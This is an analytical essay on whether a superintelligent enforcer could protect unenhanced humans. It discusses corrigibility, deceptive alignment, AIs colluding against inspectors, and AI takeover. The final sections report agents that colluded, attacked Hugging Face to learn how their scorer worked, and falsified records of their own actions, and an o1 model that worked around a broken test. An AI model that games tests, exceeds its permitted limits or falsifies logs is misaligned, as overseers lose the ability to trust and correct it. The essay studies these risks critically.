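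This works only if the failures are independent. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that something corrupts all five at once, such as a persuasive argument or a flaw in their shared design, the chance of lasting a million years falls from 99% to about 36%. Adding more copies of the same design won't reduce this shared risk.

Repeated handovers make the target harder to reach. If the enforcer were replaced by a successor every 200 years, there would be 5,000 handovers in a million years. Even if nothing else went wrong, keeping the 99% chance would require each handover to have no more than about a one in 500,000 chance of failing. Nobody knows how to make even one handover that reliable, and people would have the least experience with the first.

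Error correction also preserves the founders' mistakes, because it only detects changes from the original rule. Suppose the founders define an enhanced person as anyone with an electronic device connected to her nervous system. They are thinking of implants that make people superhumanly clever, but forget about cochlear implants, which let many deaf people hear. A deaf girl then has to choose between her implant and her home. When the enforcer wakes its untouched copies and asks them about her case, they all agree that she has to choose, because they all have the same definition.

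Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. They also point out that the founders don't have to make it permanent at the start, but could aim for a few decades, then a few centuries, and add more protection as they learned what they wanted to keep. For a homeland this seems much wiser than starting with a million-year charter, because the deaf girl's parents could get the definition changed while change was still fairly easy. But a later majority could also use those early decades to abolish the homeland.

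### An enforcer that improves its own morals

If the enforcer could reflect on its values, it might discover the mistake about cochlear implants without waiting for a vote. An article in Forethought's newsletter defends a broader version of this idea, that humans should hand over power to AIs that are smart, reflective and virtuous. Its author would do so only with guarantees that the AIs had these qualities, and he accepts that some ways of handing over power might be very bad.

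Several readers criticized the condition. One agreed that handing over power could be good under ideal conditions, but thought it would be hard to solve alignment and to verify, "robustly, forever", that somebody had. Another was more worried about capture. He argued that states and powerful companies can rewrite an AI completely, so whoever controls the AIs would control every institution they ran. He thought a parliament of several models wouldn't be much safer, because a small conspiracy could manipulate them all.

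The author replied that AIs under a giant company's influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so his proposal wouldn't apply to them. The reader answered that a company could make its AIs virtuous to encourage people to hand over power, and then use its keys to take control. This seems right, because anyone with the keys could change the AI's values right after the handover. The reader added that, given enough time, the chance of somebody doing this approaches 100%. That would be true if the risk stayed the same every year, but not if the builders destroyed every key. But then nobody could correct the AI if it turned out not to be virtuous.

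Another reader thought less was at stake for ordinary people, because most humans already have almost no say over the largest political questions. They might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent emperor than they have today. Many people in a homeland might accept that trade if all they wanted was to farm and be left alone. Pettit would still object, because he considers even a kind emperor a master.

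A further objection, especially serious for unenhanced humans, came from a reader who asked what would happen if reflective AIs concluded that human values were wrong. The AIs might then have a reason to take control, with or without people's consent. An enforcer that reasoned its way to a better rule about implants could also conclude that a planet is too much to reserve for one kind of mind. The founders could require it to put both conclusions to the residents and act only on the ones they approved. If the residents approved the implant rule but refused to give up the planet, the enforcer would let the deaf girl stay and leave the planet to them, but only as long as it still believed, on reflection, that their approval mattered.

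## Whether alignment has to be solved first

If an enforcer's restraint depends on what it believes, the residents are only as safe as the motives its builders gave it. It acts without waiting for permission, and nobody may be able to recall it once it is in place. It will also face situations that nobody could test beforehand, such as the first attack by a mind as capable as itself. It therefore seems that somebody has to solve alignment before anyone switches an enforcer on, though there may be ways around this. The builders could give the enforcer a smaller job, a mostly indifferent AI might turn out to be slightly kind, or a selfish one might prefer trade to theft. People could also refuse to build a superintelligence.

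### The first try that counts

The best-known argument for solving alignment first is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. His standard for success is very low. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says that if anyone survives, somebody has solved alignment. An enforcer that kept a few people alive in a laboratory would meet this standard, so a homeland needs much more.

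Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Scientists normally find such ideas by failing and trying again. But if an AI able to kill everyone has the wrong goals, there is no second attempt, so the methods have to work on what he calls the "first critical try".

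Developers can practise on weaker AIs, but much of his argument is about why that practice may not carry over to stronger ones. In training, an AI acts, something scores the result, and the developers' software adjusts the AI towards higher scores. Developers can't train an enforcer by letting it repeatedly run the Earth badly, so they would have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour lasted in dangerous ones. Some faults may not show up until then. For instance, an AI that can't overthrow its makers never has to decide whether to do so.

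Good behaviour in training also wouldn't prove that an enforcer cared about the farmers, since one that wanted to rule would treat them well too if it knew its makers were watching. Examining its internal workings might reveal the difference, but Yudkowsky warns that if developers keep retraining the AI until their detector stops finding hostile thoughts, they may remove the thoughts or only make them harder to detect.

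His main evidence that training can go wrong like this is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but it didn't produce people who cared about doing so for its own sake. The mismatch mattered much more once people were clever enough to invent contraception. He thinks abilities carry over to new situations better than values do, because observations correct mistaken beliefs. An enforcer that misjudges a missile's path will see the missile land somewhere else, but no observation will contradict a slightly wrong idea of what it owes the residents.

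Evolution is a single case, and it differs from AI training in ways that could matter. Developers can choose training examples, look inside a model and stop when something seems odd, none of which natural selection could do. Yudkowsky replies that this is the only time such a process has produced general intelligence, and that the intelligence then stopped pursuing what it had been selected for. The analogy is a good reason to distrust present methods, but it gives much less support to his view that using them would almost certainly kill everyone.

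He also doesn't think that having many AIs avoids the problem. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out, because they could check one another's promises by reasoning about each other's code, and humans couldn't. Suppose one AI designs a machine and another inspects it for hidden dangers. If the designer secretly wants a universe full of staples and the inspector wants one full of paperclips, the designer can promise the inspector half the universe for letting the machine through. Such deals require AIs to read one another's intentions very reliably, which may be harder than he expects.

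### A sovereign or an AI that accepts correction

Yudkowsky describes two ways to align such an AI and warns against confusing them. The first is to build a sovereign that pursues exactly what humanity would want on reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), so that it is safe even though it accepts no correction. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all of humanity's values but lets people stop it.

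Arbital reserves CEV for people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets. Even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define, so the AI would first have to learn what its programmers meant by it. CEV would run on top of a system for interpreting instructions, which would run on top of a system for learning goals. If each layer had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 73%.

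Repeated attempts might not help. According to Arbital, if a team rejected a dozen versions of CEV because their answers looked wrong, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws the team couldn't see.

Yudkowsky thinks a corrigible AI would be easier to build, but still too hard for anyone to build safely on the first try. He compares it to taking a machine that has learned arithmetic and training it to answer 555 for 222 + 222. It may give that answer throughout training, but everything else it has learned about addition implies 444, and the exception will probably fail on new sums. Accepting shutdown is a similar exception, because almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to stay on. Researchers at MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown, and they didn't find one.

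Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop in 2001, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They don't want the halt to last forever. On the book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they endorse the idea of one day building minds that surpass humanity.

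### Giving the enforcer a smaller job

A limited enforcer needs to understand much less about human values than a sovereign guided by CEV. Arbital recommends a limited task for the first AI and suggests that people could agree in advance to try CEV with a second one.

Yudkowsky also thinks the first powerful AI should do a single large task, but he doubts that this would make it safe. The task has to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't do that. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power the task would take. He says harmlessness alone is easy to get, since even a sponge is harmless, but a sponge wouldn't stop a rival company from destroying the world six months later.

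Limiting an AI's goals doesn't limit its abilities either. In another of his examples, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An enforcer that can find a secret laboratory in a basement can also find a dissident there, and one that can shoot down a warship can shoot down a ship full of refugees.

Giving the AI a smaller job helps if its builders might forget something important, but it does little if the AI is deceiving them. Suppose that CEV requires a thousand judgements about value to come out right, that a limited enforcer requires ten, and that each has an independent 99% chance. The limited enforcer gets everything right 90% of the time, while CEV succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Now add a 50% chance that training has produced an AI that only pretends to share its makers' aims. The limited enforcer's chance of success falls to 45%, and shortening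 its list of judgements cannot raise that above 50%.

### Relying on slight concern

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault was meant to show that an AI wouldn't have a motive to spare humans just because doing so took few resources. He was answering the idea that a mostly indifferent AI might leave humans alone for that reason. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Whether an AI would keep people alive therefore depends on whether it wants to, not on the size of the Solar System, since one planet's energy is easily enough.

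In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that the motive could come from the training data. An AI that has learned from human writing might feel about humans roughly as people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want to let it die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. He also thinks it helps that a superintelligence would have no use for humans, since factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them.

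Horses give some support to this hope. Engines have taken over their work, but many horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. *But why would the AI kill us?* accepts the example but says that getting an AI to care about humans in that way is "a big alignment problem" that nobody yet knows how to solve.

Slight concern is therefore a small amount of alignment, as Nesov says, and the hope is that weak methods or luck could produce it. One of his readers thinks the balance would be very fragile, because an AI that valued humans slightly less would find a better use for their resources, and they would die out. An AI that valued them slightly more would give their opinions some weight and share real power with them.

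Even an AI with the right amount of concern might not save anyone who is alive now. Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everybody die, including every farmer in the homeland, and restart humanity later, when it was more convenient. It could do this using genetic data and internet archives, with AIs pretending to be the other members of society at first.

An AI that cares only slightly about people also has a weak motive to guard them. Leaving Earth alone only requires it to give up a little sunlight, while defending Earth may require it to risk a war with another superintelligence. This would matter less if the AI had no serious rivals, in which case the main danger to the residents would be the AI itself.

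### When trade might be better than theft

A misaligned AI might treat people tolerably if it profited from them. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc that humans own, so it must either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then makes the humans' position in the model steadily worse.

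| The humans' position | What the AI does if they are lucky | What this requires | What it does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing it costs them less than putting up with the theft | Steals |
| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a modest share | The AI is patient | Steals, and many of them leave |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Taxes them | The AI is patient | Steals, and they produce little afterwards |
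| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | The AI is patient enough to wait for delivery | Ignores them |

The last case works because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If people produce only what they need to live on, robbing them isn't worth the trouble, so an AI that wants more has to pay them first.

Residents under a single enforcer would be closest to the third case. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *T* what it gets each year from a tax that leaves people a reason to keep working, and *s* what it gets in each later year from people it has robbed. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values something it will get next year compared with having the same thing today. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

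*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, let *S* be 100, *T* be 30 and *s* be 5. The AI will tax people if *δ* is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If it values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's, taxing is worth 300 to it and stealing is worth 145. At 50%, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 105.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, people can't leave, and the AI is impatient. Some researchers want to give AIs short-term goals so that the AIs have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with no interest in the future would have every reason to take everything immediately.

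A patient AI might even defend the Earth, since a raider would be taking the AI's income. It might also pay for schools and hospitals if they raised output. But Thompson accepts that the same reasoning could describe a rational slave-owner, and it gives the AI no reason to protect a retired farmer who no longer produces anything.

The argument depends on humans producing something that the AI wants and can't get more easily without them. In the model, robbing people always leaves the AI with less income in later years than taxing them would. But if the AI could replace them with machines that produced 40 a year from the same land, then with a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything and replacing the people would be worth 460, compared with 300 from taxing them. The AI's patience would no longer protect people, because the more it cared about the future, the more it would gain from the machines.

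Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, relies on comparative advantage to explain why the AI would leave the work to humans. Yudkowsky objects that this principle shows how two parties can gain by trading if both go on existing, but not that a person's work is worth more than the land and sunlight that keep her alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but buying them enough hay wasn't always profitable.

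*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are unlikely to share the fate of horses, because they can specialise, invent new ways of working with machines, and spend the wealth that automation creates for them. A commenter worries that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that it will pay enough to feed them. People who declined enhancement would probably find it harder than most to keep up with new kinds of work. Their wealth might feed them, but only while the AI respected their ownership of it.

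Thompson thinks that even if the AI wanted nothing from humans, they might be able to offer it something in return for doing less damage, much as a town could pay a factory to pollute less. But it would be difficult to find something to offer an AI that wants nothing they have.

### Refusing to build superintelligence

Humans could avoid the problem by not building any mind that strong. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks the greatest danger comes from combining three properties in one system: autonomy, generality, and intelligence at or above the highest human level. He would let developers build powerful "Tool AI" that avoids this combination, such as a system that helps doctors find treatments but leaves the decisions to them.

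He proposes that governments require developers to report how much computing power they use to train and run AI, and put hard caps on both uses through the law and through security features in the chips. Governments would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and apply tougher rules to riskier systems. He thinks governments could enforce all this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

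If it worked, unenhanced humans would keep the whole Earth without needing a guard, because there would be no superintelligences to guard against. It would also deal with a danger that alignment alone can't remove. Aguirre points out that even an AI that reliably did what its owners wanted could concentrate power in a few giant companies.

*AGI Ruin* objects that restraint by the strongest developers only delays the danger. As chips and methods improve, weaker and weaker groups can build a dangerous AI. If the cost halved every two years, a project that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in twenty years, and inspectors would have to watch far more organisations. Yudkowsky thinks the danger would end only if hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. In his 2024 piece on sunlight, he nonetheless names an international treaty to shut down all superintelligence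 development as an answer.

A treaty like that would need some of the same surveillance as an enforcer. Inspectors would have to know what people were doing with large numbers of chips, and perhaps eventually with small ones. But the inspectors would be human, and the governments that employed them could replace them.

Nesov thinks people overestimate how much humanity would lose by waiting. A thousand years of preparation would use up very little of the time in which it could settle the universe. He argues that almost all the serious dangers over such a period are man-made, and that a world able to maintain a pause on AI could probably control those too. This is his reply to people who fear that another disaster, such as war, would end civilisation first. He recognises that people alive today would lose out, because they might miss treatments that could greatly extend their lives.

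Aguirre doesn't rule out building more sovereign systems later, and he hopes they would be like wise and powerful benefactors. He wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build them, and only once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Refusal would then postpone the question of an enforcer until people knew more about alignment, provided nobody broke the ban in the meantime.

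### Whether AI agents keep to their limits

Nobody can test a superintelligent enforcer yet, but people can observe whether existing AI agents stay within their limits. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings the following month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

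METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test, so they looked for ways to get a passing score without solving them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

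Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, adds in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

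These agents resemble an enforcer more than a chatbot does, because they had permission to attack one target and then attacked another. An enforcer would also have permission to use force within limits, and it might also have an impossible task. If its charter required it to ensure that no weapon ever reached Earth, it might find that no permitted method could guarantee this and start looking for methods that weren't permitted.

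The incident weakens the case for plans in which copies of one AI watch one another. A single internal model was responsible for most of the activity, and its copies helped one another far more than they restrained one another. Enforcers from different teams might behave differently, but the incident provides little evidence either way.

It is much harder to say how often such agents would break their limits. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that joined the message exchange, but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the test. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found the messages.

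The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that no important removal went unexplained. The inquiry did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training caused such behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse, and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

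A less capable AI had also worked around a broken test in 2024. OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a piece of software that had failed to start, and the model started the software in a way that made it output the answer. Yudkowsky argues that this persistence comes from training AIs to solve hard problems, so companies can't easily remove it without losing that ability. He doubts that training an AI to be persistent only on ordinary problems would still work once the AI was smart enough to think about that training. An enforcer would need to be very persistent, because its opponents would try to make its job impossible.

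It helps that this fault appeared while people could still investigate it. Yudkowsky agrees that such early warnings are useful if they include every problem that would later be fatal and if the solutions still work on a much more capable AI. The July incident by itself meets neither condition, but it does show that developers can't assume an AI will respect a limit just because it understands the limit.

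They would learn less from a clean record than they did from this failure. If an AI passes *n* independent tests without breaking a limit, its true rate of violations could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that is 0.3%, so an enforcer that made one comparable decision a day could break a limit about once a year. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, the enforcer would need a chance of failure below one in 100 million per year. Showing this would take about 300 million simulated years without a failure.

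Those figures also assume that the AI behaves the same in the tests as it would on the job. The agents in July spent a great deal of effort working out how the scorer would judge them, partly because they wrongly believed it would check how they got their answers. A superintelligence would probably guess better what its examiners were checking.
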